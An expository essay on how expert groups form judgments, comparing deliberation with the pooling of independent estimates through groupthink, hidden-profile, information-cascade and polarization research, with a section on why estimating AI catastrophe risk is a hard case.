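# Groupthink, deliberation and the pooling of independent expert judgments

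## Two ways for a group of experts to reach a judgment

When a decision depends on something nobody can measure directly, governments, companies and scientific bodies often ask a group of experts, who must turn their separate opinions into one answer. Suppose the owner of a nuclear plant asks ten seismologists how likely it is that an earthquake in the next fifty years will shake the site harder than the plant can withstand. The ten could meet for two days, study the fault maps, argue, and sign a joint statement putting the chance at about 2 percent. Or each could write down a probability alone, and a clerk could combine the ten figures.

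Suppose the envelopes hold estimates of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 30 percent. The mean is 5 percent and the median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 2 percent, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the estimates. The gap between the two results comes mostly from the seismologist who wrote 30. She may have made a mistake, or she may have dug a trench near the site last summer and found traces of an old rupture that the other nine don't know about. The clerk cannot tell which. A meeting could reveal this evidence if she mentions it, but she might not if her nine colleagues have already settled on 2 percent by the time her turn comes.

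The meeting is an example of *deliberation*, in which a group exchanges reasons, usually to reach a shared judgment. The group need not be unanimous. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, notes that earlier theorists of public deliberation took consensus as its goal, while current ones accept that dissent may persist and so leave room for a vote. The envelopes are an example of *aggregation*, which combines separately given judgments by a fixed rule such as a vote, a mean or a median. Sunstein (2004), in *Group Judgments*, adds information markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as the group's probability. Markets are closer to aggregation because traders need not give reasons, but the traders' judgments are not fully separate, since everyone can see the running price.

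An *independent judgment* is one that a member forms without knowing what the others think. *Private information* is evidence or reasoning that one member has and the others lack. *Dissent* is openly stated disagreement with the view that most of the group holds or is about to adopt. A member who disagrees but keeps quiet is not dissenting, and to an outsider her silence looks like agreement.

Statisticians also use "independent" in a stronger sense, meaning that knowing one person's errors doesn't help you predict another's. Envelopes ensure only the weaker kind of independence. Ten seismologists who work from the same catalogue of past earthquakes can write their figures without conferring and still all miss in the same direction, which is called *correlated error*. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, a survey of how groups come to know things, trace such failures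 to common causes, including shared evidence, shared theories and even the temperature of the room.

### What "consensus" can mean

People use the word "consensus" for at least three situations, and an outsider can learn quite different things from each.

In the simplest case, everyone happens to agree. Each of the ten believes, for her own reasons, that the chance is 2 percent. They may not know that they agree. Astola and Alfano (2024), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Social Epistemology*, distinguish mutual knowledge, where each member knows something, from common knowledge, where each also knows that the others know it. The experts can share a belief in this way without meeting. According to *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014), consensus within scientific specialties does not result from deliberation.

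In other cases, the experts all agree to sign the same statement. They commit to it as members of the panel, even if one privately estimates 1 percent and another 6. Some sign because the text is close enough to their view, others perhaps because holding out would be too difficult. Members can also sign honestly without reporting their own beliefs. In *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, a European review of heat treatments for processed pig protein, the experts first gave private judgments and then agreed on a range for each process. The organisers told them that this consensus was neither an average nor a compromise, and asked them what a "rational impartial observer" would conclude after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion.

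Finally, a rule can yield one answer while the members still disagree. The mean of the estimates in the ten envelopes is 5 percent, though none of the experts wrote 5. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe such aggregate beliefs as mere summaries of what the members believe. A headline reading "experts put the risk at 5 percent" can lead readers to think the experts share that belief.

Earthquake specialists have had to work this out in practice. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, wrote guidance for studies of exactly the kind of question in the example, and they listed four things that a panel might agree on:

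1. the same value for an unknown quantity;
2. the same probability distribution over its possible values;
3. a composite distribution that represents the panel;
4. a composite distribution that represents the whole scientific community.

The first two are shared beliefs. The other two are agreements about how to describe a disagreement. Budnitz and colleagues aimed for the last because they had found that experts agree far more easily on how to represent their differences than on the science. Such a statement can tell an outsider more than a single figure because it preserves the range of opinion, which many consensus documents leave out. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that expert opinions are often more diverse than documents such as risk assessment reports convey.

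A panel's result can change a good deal depending on whether the panel is trying to represent its own members or the wider field. Budnitz and colleagues recall a study in which one expert gave a probability of one to future earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that expert's view counts for a fifth of the result. If the aim is to represent the wider field, and the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would take this view, Budnitz and colleagues suggest giving it a weight of one in a hundred. The worry is that this rule would also give very little weight to the woman with the trench. But under their definition, an expert is an outlier only if her view is far from the others' and she cannot support it with data or reasoning that they find solid. Checking this requires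 hearing her reasons, which she doesn't give by submitting only "30" in an envelope.

### Three ways for a group to be wrong

Groups make different kinds of mistakes, and a procedure that removes one kind may have no effect on another or make it worse. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use a game to explain the differences. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should answer 0.25. In the paper, each forecaster plays alone, but the game extends easily to a group of ten.

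Suppose all ten wrongly believe that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each answers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the mean is 0.36, and it would be the same with a thousand forecasters. This is a *shared bias*, and discussion will not help unless somebody in the group has a reason to doubt the 60 percent.

Now suppose that each forecaster has seen some unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two. Those who saw heads answer 0.5 and those who saw tails answer 0. They are all wrong, but their errors mostly cancel, so the average of a large group is close to 0.25. This is *scattered individual error*, or noise.

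Last, suppose nine forecasters have seen nothing and the tenth has seen the first toss come up tails. She knows that two heads are impossible and answers 0; the others answer 0.25. The mean is 0.225 and the median 0.25, so her information barely changes the group's answer, if at all. In a meeting, she could have corrected the others with one sentence. This is a *failure to use what some member knows*.

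Satopää and colleagues model real forecasts by assuming a hidden quantity that sums every signal bearing on an event. The event happens if the sum is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of that quantity. Bias is the average gap between the reading and the quantity, information is the covariance of the two, and noise is the remaining variance in the reading. They applied the model to predictions that participants in the Good Judgment Project, a research team, made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened (scored as 1 or 0). Removing all noise would have cut the comparison groups' score by roughly half. Removing bias or supplying full information would each have cut it by about a quarter.

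Noise may not be the main source of error in every setting. These were yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, and the detailed figures come from forecasts made thirty days before the answer was known. The "information" in the model also covers more than the failure in the coin game, because it includes everything a forecaster lacks, even facts that no colleague had.

The proportions matter because the remedies differ. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues report that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and some more complex formulas also reduce bias and draw out more information. Error that comes from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows, which is why *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) looks for corrections beyond the plain mean.

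Discussion can spread both knowledge and mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, with forecasters on different teams in the same year, using data on 1,894 people in 281 teams. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and trios 1.21 times as often. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so this association does not prove that seeing each other's forecasts caused the overlap. People can also share more of their errors while making fewer errors overall. Among the trained forecasters whom Satopää and colleagues studied, those whom the organisers had assigned to teams scored 0.14, against 0.19 for those working alone, where lower is better.

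### Judging a panel from outside

The plant's owner cannot redo the seismology, and neither can a minister or a journalist. Outsiders have to practise some *deference*, adopting a view because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons themselves. Astola and Alfano discuss how a layperson can decide which of two apparent experts to trust when they contradict each other. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, they list rough guides that include the experts' track records, their conflicts of interest and the broader consensus among other experts.

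The strength of a consensus as evidence depends on how the experts reached it. Ten sealed estimates of 2 percent are strong evidence if the ten experts worked from different data, but hardly stronger than one estimate if they all relied on the same catalogue. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the general point about voting that the available evidence limits how reliable a majority can be, and that adding voters who have seen only that evidence does not raise the limit. A joint statement with ten signatures is just as ambiguous, because the signatories may have tested each other's arguments for two days and dropped the bad ones, or nine of them may have gone along with whoever spoke first.

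Unfortunately, an outsider cannot tell from the visible signs which of these cases applies. Sunstein, in a review of the research, reports that group discussion usually narrows the range of opinion and makes members more confident, whether or not their conclusion is correct. A final statement mostly shows how closely the members agree and how confident they are. To judge the panel, the outsider would need to know what each member thought before the discussion, who changed their mind afterwards, and why.

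### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Both methods are harder to apply to the chance that AI systems will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, than to earthquakes. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count past cases. Seismologists also complain of thin data, and Budnitz and colleagues say that even the sources of large earthquakes are not well understood along much of the US eastern seaboard. But seismologists can at least study earthquakes in other regions and the traces of old ones in the ground. When a risk is new and data are sparse, people usually rely on expert judgment, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* describes for threats to coastal ecosystems. An outsider who distrusts the experts on AI therefore has little else to turn to.

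Feedback is slow as well. A forecast about the next several decades can't be scored for decades, and even then there is in effect only one event to score. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event; each of their own comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. If ten AI researchers give figures from under 1 percent to 50 percent, nobody can yet say how much of the spread is noise, how much reflects knowledge that only some of them have, and whether the middle of the range is anywhere near right. A pooling rule will still produce a figure. Sunstein once asked colleagues at the University of Chicago Law School for the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle. The median answer was 200,000 pounds and the mean, because of one wild guess, was 55,790,555; the truth was 4 million. AI researchers surely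 know more about AI than law professors know about rocket fuel, but their forecasts can't yet be checked against a known answer, as the professors' guesses could.

AI safety is also a small field, and many of its members know one another, read the same papers and have worked in the same few organisations. Budnitz and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect independence from experts with similar backgrounds and information, even in seismology, a much older discipline. Agreement among AI safety researchers could therefore reflect either a strong case or their shared background. When they disagree with other experts, they may know something the others don't, or they may have a bias the others don't have.

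The three main positions on what such a group should do differ largely over which kind of error is most dangerous. The first is to keep judgments separate and combine them by rule, because averaging removes scattered error with little effort, while discussion tends to keep people from sharing what they privately know. The psychologist Irving Janis named this danger *groupthink*, and the philosopher Miriam Solomon sees it in scientific deliberation. The second is to deliberate, because a formula cannot detect a bad argument or a false assumption that everyone shares. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* cites Helen Longino as seeing rational deliberation as the foundation of scientific objectivity, and *Collective Intelligence* calls simple aggregation a poor substitute for deliberation except in limited circumstances. The third is to collect private estimates first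 and discuss them afterwards, as the pig-protein panel did, so that the woman with the trench writes down her 30 percent before she hears anyone else's figure and then has to explain it.

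## The argument that discussion suppresses dissent and private information

One argument for keeping judgments separate is that people in meetings don't always share useful information they have. The philosopher Miriam Solomon put this case to her own discipline in *Groupthink versus The Wisdom of Crowds* (2006). She objected that the psychological evidence on groups often contradicts a view philosophers have tended to hold since Plato, that people reason better together than alone. On that view, colleagues catch each other's mistakes, question each other's assumptions and supply missing evidence. Solomon places Mill, Popper and Longino in this tradition.

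### Solomon's argument

Solomon judges a way of forming beliefs by its results. Rolin and Wray (2008) explain in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* that in her book *Social Empiricism* (2001) she counts any scientific practice as rational if it leads to empirical success or truth, whether or not it looks logical or objective. Empirical success here means predicting new phenomena, explaining known ones or controlling natural processes. By this standard, discussion has to produce better answers to count as rational, however reasonable it seems.

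The 2006 paper adds a premise about groups. According to Ritola, in *Deliberative Democracy, the Deliberating Agent, and Critical Thinking*, Solomon holds that deliberation may lead members to suppress relevant data and may preserve or amplify their initial errors. So a discussion is not necessarily better than having the same people think alone and answer separately. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* attributes a stronger conclusion to her, that group deliberation harms empirical success because it often involves groupthink. Some well-documented failures are enough to support the weaker conclusion, but the stronger one requires evidence that failures outweigh corrections, which a list of failures can't provide.

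Solomon also argues that if reflecting together on reasons can make beliefs worse, then being justified cannot consist in having reasons that one can find by reflection. Ritola thinks this goes too far, and he seems to be right. Someone can hold that justified belief requires such reasons and still accept that people do best to answer some questions separately before discussing them. The evidence instead undermines the assumption that discussion always improves reasoning.

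Solomon thinks dissent has value even if the two sides never talk, because it keeps information available that a consensus would drop. On the traditional view, dissent is useful because it provokes criticism, which sharpens everyone's views and eventually brings agreement. In *Consensus in Science* (2001), Solomon pointed to many historical cases of scientific progress without consensus and called for an "epistemology of dissent".

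In *Social Empiricism*, Solomon proposes a standard for how much dissent a field should have. She calls anything that influences the direction of research a *decision vector*. Some decision vectors are empirical, such as a preference for a theory because it predicted something new. Non-empirical ones include peer pressure, deference to authority, competitiveness and a taste for elegance. She refuses to call these biases, because their effect depends on circumstances. For example, a desire for fame can push one scientist to higher standards and another to fraud. She asks the community as a whole to meet two conditions. Empirical vectors should favour each theory in proportion to its empirical successes, and non-empirical vectors should be spread equally among all theories that have any success.

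Suppose theory A explains six findings about a disease, and theory B explains three others that A cannot. Under Solomon's rule, the evidence should favour A about twice as strongly as B, while prestige, friendship and ambition should favour both equally. She allows consensus only on a theory that has all the empirical successes available in its domain, so the field should not agree on A until A also explains B's three findings. If a conference persuaded everyone to accept A, nobody would have much reason to work on those three.

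Solomon doubts that "an invisible hand of reason" will distribute research effort well among theories, so she thinks someone has to monitor the distribution. Her recommendations are therefore mostly for funders and makers of science policy. An individual scientist need only work on a theory with some empirical success, and need not assess the whole field impartially.

This part of Solomon's work has drawn heavy criticism. Rolin and Wray point out that even if ambition or deference sometimes spreads effort usefully, it doesn't follow that scientists should indulge them, since such motives can also lead a whole community astray. They add that policy makers cannot identify the relevant factors. A funder following Solomon's rule would have to know why each scientist favours a particular theory, which the scientist may not know herself. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The devil is in the (historical)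 details* (2008), objects that arguably no theory has ever met Solomon's standard for consensus, including plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. She also faults Solomon for ignoring how people have used dissent as a political tool against scientific evidence. These are serious objections to a policy for science, but they weaken the claim about meetings much less, because that claim depends on how people behave in them.

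Solomon's later writing is less critical of consensus. In *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* (2022), a note for a conference session, she writes that by 2015 she appreciated the importance of consensus in medicine, including its consensus conferences. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, she says that expert agreement can be additional evidence for the experts' conclusions but should not be mistaken for certainty, and that laypeople should examine how the experts reached it.

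### Sunstein's related case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached similar conclusions about bodies that have to make decisions, such as juries, panels of judges and government agencies. A jury has to return a verdict and can't leave a question open for decades as a scientific field can, so Sunstein cannot simply recommend preserving disagreement. He wants groups to find out what their members know before they decide.

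In *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets*, Sunstein (2006) says that some members keep quiet because they defer to information that others have already announced, and others because they fear disapproval. Deferring needn't involve cowardice or bias. In *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, a summary of a later book by Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie, Collins gives the example of a colleague called Jane. If you know that Jane is knowledgeable and has good judgment, her support for a project is evidence in its favour and you should take it into account, but doing so causes trouble when she is wrong.

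Both Sunstein and Solomon lean on Janis, though neither regards the failures he described as unavoidable.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, but Janis turned it into a theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which he revised in 1982. Janis used the word for the way members of a close-knit group think when they want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically.

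Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Janis wanted to know why President Kennedy's able advisers had let such a weak plan go ahead. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had put his objections to Kennedy in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not speaking up. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had told him that the president's mind was made up and that he should not push his doubts further.

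Janis found the same pattern in the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and he added the Watergate cover-up in the later edition. For contrast he studied two decisions that he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Many of the people who handled the missile crisis had also taken part in the Bay of Pigs decision, but Kennedy had changed how they worked. He stayed away from some meetings and had subgroups develop rival options.

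Janis named three kinds of conditions that make groupthink likely. The main one is cohesiveness, which he thought necessary but not sufficient. The second is faults in how the group is organised: isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, a lack of methodical procedures, and members who share a background and ideology. The third is strain on the group from an outside threat, a recent failure or a moral dilemma.

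He listed eight symptoms by which an observer could recognise the condition:

1. an illusion of invulnerability, which encourages risk-taking;
2. unquestioned belief in the group's own morality;
3. rationalising away warnings;
4. stereotyped views of opponents as weak, evil or stupid;
5. self-censorship of doubts;
6. an illusion of unanimity, with members taking silence for agreement;
7. direct pressure on anyone who dissents, often as a question of loyalty;
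8. "mindguards", members who protect the group from unwelcome information.

Janis predicted that groups with most of these symptoms would consider few alternatives, neglect the risks of their preferred option, search for information selectively and make no contingency plans.

### How the theory fared in tests

Later researchers found less support for groupthink than its fame suggests. In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected that most of the evidence came from retrospective studies of disasters. An analyst who already knows that a decision went wrong can easily see self-censorship in the minutes, and may never check how many good decisions came from meetings with the same features. Aldag and Fuller also thought the theory assumed too readily that pressure to agree must be harmful.

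Experimental results were mixed. In a laboratory test published in 1977, Matie Flowers varied how well the members of small teams knew each other and how their leader behaved. Teams proposed fewer solutions and brought up fewer of the available facts when their leader announced a view at the start and discouraged other views. Cohesiveness made no detectable difference, although Janis thought it the most important condition for groupthink. James Esser's review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), also found little experimental support for the role of cohesiveness and somewhat more for that of directive leaders.

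In *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making*, Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined the earlier tests statistically and found that the effect of cohesiveness depended on what held a group together, which may explain why the results had been so mixed. Groups tended to make worse decisions the more their cohesiveness came from members liking one another, and better decisions the more it came from commitment to the task. Janis's theory does not clearly separate these two kinds of cohesiveness, which can look much the same from outside.

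Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis, in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998), counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies since the first edition of Janis's book. Groups are expensive to study, and researchers found many parts of the theory hard to measure. Few studies tested the whole model, and those that tested parts of it seldom confirmed every part they tested. The theory's central case, the Bay of Pigs, also looks less secure than it did. Roderick Kramer, in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), used records released after Janis wrote to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explain the decision better than his advisers' wish for harmony.

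So the evidence gives little reason to think that discussion will lead a close-knit group to a disastrous decision. This would seriously weaken Solomon's argument if it depended on Janis's full theory, but she assumes only that discussion often hides relevant data or amplifies errors. Experimenters have reproduced both effects in groups of strangers with no loyalty to one another.

### Hidden profiles

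A *hidden profile* is a decision in which group members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. For example, three members might be choosing between A and B. Option B has three merits, which all the members know. Option A has six, but each member knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each member therefore compares two merits with three and prefers B. If they pooled their facts, they would see that A has six merits to B's three.

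Discussion ought to fix this, since the three members together hold everything they need. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether it does in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Students read descriptions of three candidates for student body president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A had the most favourable traits. In some groups, every member read the complete descriptions. In others, each member saw only a few of A's strengths, but the group as a whole still held the complete descriptions.

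| What members had read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions, with most members leaning towards B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions, with members divided between B and C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped the fully informed groups but made no difference to groups whose members leaned the same wrong way. Groups with divided members did worse than their members did individually. Their disagreement did not bring out the missing facts, because it was about options B and C.

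Stasser and Titus explained the result partly by arithmetic. Suppose each member mentions any given fact she knows with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* members know a fact, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take *p* = 0.3 in the example with three members. A merit of B, which all three know, comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a merit of A, which only one knows, comes up with probability 0.3. On average, discussion brings up about two of B's three merits and 1.8 of A's six. A member who adds what she hears to what she already knew ends up with an average of 3.2 merits for A and three for B. The two options therefore look nearly equal to her, although the calculation assumes that no one is afraid to speak.

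Later work fits the pattern. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna's *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups* (1989) found that groups brought up 46 percent of the facts that all members knew and 18 percent of those that only one member knew. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod's *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009) combined 72 studies and found that teams that shared more information performed better, particularly when members shared information that others lacked.

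Besides sampling, the way people judge facts and speakers plays a part. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm* (2003), had people form a preference from a misleading subset of the facts, then gave them all the facts. Many kept their first choice because they rated the facts that supported it as more important and more believable. Gwen Wittenbaum, Anne Hubbell and Cynthia Zuckerman, in *Mutual Enhancement* (1999), found that people judge a speaker as more competent when she mentions things they already know than when she mentions something new.

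The design of these experiments limits how far they support Solomon, because the researchers built the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead. Nobody knows how often real expert panels face such decisions. Experts can also often guess that a colleague with a different specialty knows different things, which students with randomly divided leaflets cannot. The results do not by themselves favour voting either, since, as defenders of deliberation stress, the three members in the example would have voted for B without any discussion.

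### Information cascades

In a hidden profile, people fail to mention facts, whereas in an *information cascade* they deliberately set their own evidence aside, and each is right to do so. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each of 101 people gets a private signal that is right two times in three, and the signals' errors are independent. They announce their verdicts one after another, without revealing their signals. Each person weighs the earlier verdicts together with her own signal and follows her signal when the evidence is evenly balanced.

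The first person announces what her signal shows. The second does the same, because her signal either agrees with the first or cancels it out, and in a tie she goes with her own. If both say "true", the third person can infer that both signals pointed to "true". He then says "true" even if his own signal points to "false", because two signals outweigh one. Since he would say "true" whatever his signal, the fourth person learns nothing from his verdict. She is in the same position he was, as is everyone after her, so no one's evidence from the third person on is revealed to the others.

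The first two signals are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They differ with probability 4/9, in which case the third person is in the same position as the first. A wrong cascade therefore forms with probability (1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9), or one in five. After six people, a cascade, right or wrong, has begun in 91 percent of cases.

If the same 101 people had cast sealed votes instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Judging in a queue, they are right 80 percent of the time, about as often as a secret vote among five. A hundred agreeing verdicts from the queue are worth only two signals, or odds of four to one, though an outsider might take them as overwhelming evidence. The odds stay the same however long the queue grows.

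In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether people ignore their own information to follow earlier announcements. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", the other with the proportions reversed, and chose one urn at random. Six students took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from, and were paid for a correct answer. When the early announcements made it rational for later students to ignore their own draws, they did so in about seven rounds out of ten, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

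People do not follow the model exactly. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Georg Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments of this type. When following the others would have paid better, participants stuck with their own signal in most cases. They tended to abandon it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, though any odds above even should have been enough. Sticking with their own signal lowers participants' earnings but reveals more private information to the group, so real cascades should be rarer and less stable than the model predicts.

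A more basic difference between expert panels and the queue is that panel members can explain themselves. If the second speaker says "I drew an *a*", and the third says "I drew a *b*, but I'm outnumbered", then the fourth knows all three signals and no cascade starts. A committee that goes round the table asking only for verdicts is much more exposed to cascades than one whose members also say what their verdicts are based on.

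### Group polarization

Discussion can also change what members believe about the evidence they do share. In *group polarization*, a group moves further in the direction its members already leaned.

The finding grew out of a narrower one in James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT. Stoner asked students about imaginary dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new firm that might fail. Each student gave the lowest odds of success at which he would advise taking the risk. After discussing the cases, groups accepted lower odds than their members had on average beforehand. Psychologists called this the "risky shift" until they found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious. The direction of the shift depended on which way the members leaned at the start.

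Attitudes shift in the same way. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), found that French students who admired de Gaulle admired him more after discussing him, and those who disliked Americans came to dislike them more. *Group Reasoning*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1970 study by Myers and Bishop in which students with little racial prejudice became less prejudiced after talking about race with one another, while more prejudiced students became more so. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups moved left and most of the Colorado Springs groups moved right. Participants'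 anonymous answers afterwards moved too, so they were not just going along in public.

Psychologists usually give two explanations for why discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leans. The first is that members know more arguments for the side they favour, so discussion brings out more of them. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a policy that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against it. Each starts with two arguments for and one against, and after a full exchange each has six for and one against. The second explanation is that people want to be seen as holding the views their group admires, and to hold them a bit more firmly than average. When they learn where the others stand, those in the middle move further in the admired direction. Daniel Isenberg, in *Group Polarization* (1986), combined the experiments on both explanations and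 found support for each, with larger effects for the first.

The first explanation makes polarization look reasonable, and Sunstein accepts that it partly is. If several people reach the same conclusion from different premises, each has grounds for more confidence. The shift is a mistake if their premises were the same, as with seismologists who share a catalogue, or if their original lean came from a bias. Members seldom know which case they are in, and polarization makes them more confident either way. Solomon's conclusion is also harder to support. The experiments show that opinions move, but on questions such as affirmative action or what advice to give an engineer, no one can say whether they moved away from the truth.

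### Silence from pressure and silence from inference

These mechanisms look the same to an observer, because in each case a member who knew something leaves the meeting without having said it, or having agreed with everyone else. But the remedy depends on whether she kept quiet because she feared the consequences or because she sensibly concluded that the others were more likely to be right.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated conforming to avoid disapproval from conforming because other people's answers seem to be evidence. Their participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing other people give answers that were plainly wrong. Participants went along with the wrong answers less often when they answered anonymously from behind a partition than when they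 sat face to face, which suggests that some of the conformity came from a wish to avoid disapproval. They still went along sometimes when anonymous, when they had less reason to fear the group but could still treat its answers as evidence. Participants who wrote down their own judgment before hearing the others conformed much less.

Incentives can also reduce the second kind of silence. Angela Hung and Charles Plott's *Information Cascades* (2001) repeated the urn experiment but paid everyone according to whether the majority was right. People then announced what their own ball suggested more often, because a truthful report helped the group even when it was likely to be wrong, whereas in Anderson and Holt's version it would only have lost them money.

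Protecting dissenters from retaliation, or having the leader speak last, can help the seismologist who is afraid of looking foolish in front of nine colleagues, but it does little for one who has reasoned that nine competent people cannot all have missed a fault. She needs to record her 30 percent estimate before she hears theirs, or the chair needs to ask what she has observed as well as what she concludes. If she never thought to mention the trench because the discussion was about the maps everyone had studied, the chair could ask each person in turn what they know that the others probably don't.

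## The argument for combining independent estimates

Sealed estimates would be useful even if meetings never went wrong, because averaging them cancels scattered errors. The best-known example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox.

### Galton's ox and Surowiecki's conditions

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. The English statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 legible tickets in *Vox Populi* (1907). The median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1 percent above the actual weight of 1,198, though half of the guesses missed by 36 pounds or more. When a reader asked about the mean, Galton gave it as 1,197 pounds.

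Galton's result has been exaggerated in retelling. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* states that the median was more accurate than every individual guess, which cannot be right. In Galton's table, about one guess in twenty fell between 1,197 and 1,207 pounds, and those guesses were at least as accurate as the median, though nobody could have identified the visitors who made them in advance.

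The journalist James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the ox, then asked when crowds are wise. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, summarise his conditions as diversity of opinion, independence, specialised knowledge spread among the members, and a way to combine their opinions. The visitors at Plymouth roughly met these conditions. Butchers and farmers guessed alongside clerks, each wrote on a private ticket, and Galton combined the guesses afterwards. Mavrodiev and colleagues add that diversity doesn't help if everyone is ignorant, or if opinions vary widely but lean heavily to one side.

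### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result concerns yes-or-no questions. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one.

If eleven voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right when six or more of them are. The chance that exactly *k* are right is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from eleven, times 0.6 to the power *k*, times 0.4 to the power 11 − *k*. This is 0.22 for six voters, 0.24 for seven, 0.18 for eight, and 0.12 in all for nine or more, so the majority is right with probability of about 0.75. With 101 such voters, the probability would be about 0.98.

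If the other ten simply follow the first speaker, the majority is right only when she is, and the probability drops back to 0.6. Partial copying does damage too:

- If two voters copy a third and the other eight vote independently, the majority is right with probability 0.70.
- If four voters copy a fifth, it is right with probability 0.62.
- If five copy a sixth, the six of them are a majority, and the other five votes no longer matter.

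An information cascade can produce the same result even though nobody means to copy.

The theorem also works in reverse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the eleven is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about a quarter of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. The theorem doesn't establish whether voters are right more than half the time. Their record can settle that on familiar questions, but on a new kind of question people have to assume it.

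### Spread and error

For numerical estimates there is a result that needs no assumption about independence, or about how people arrived at their numbers. The political scientist and economist Scott Page called it the diversity prediction theorem in *The Difference* (2007), although statisticians had long known the algebra:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

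The average squared error of the individual estimates equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the estimates. This is because each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between her estimate and the group's mean and one between the mean and the truth. When that sum is squared and averaged over the group, the first difference gives the variance and the second gives the squared error of the mean. The cross term is zero because the estimates' differences from the mean add up to zero.

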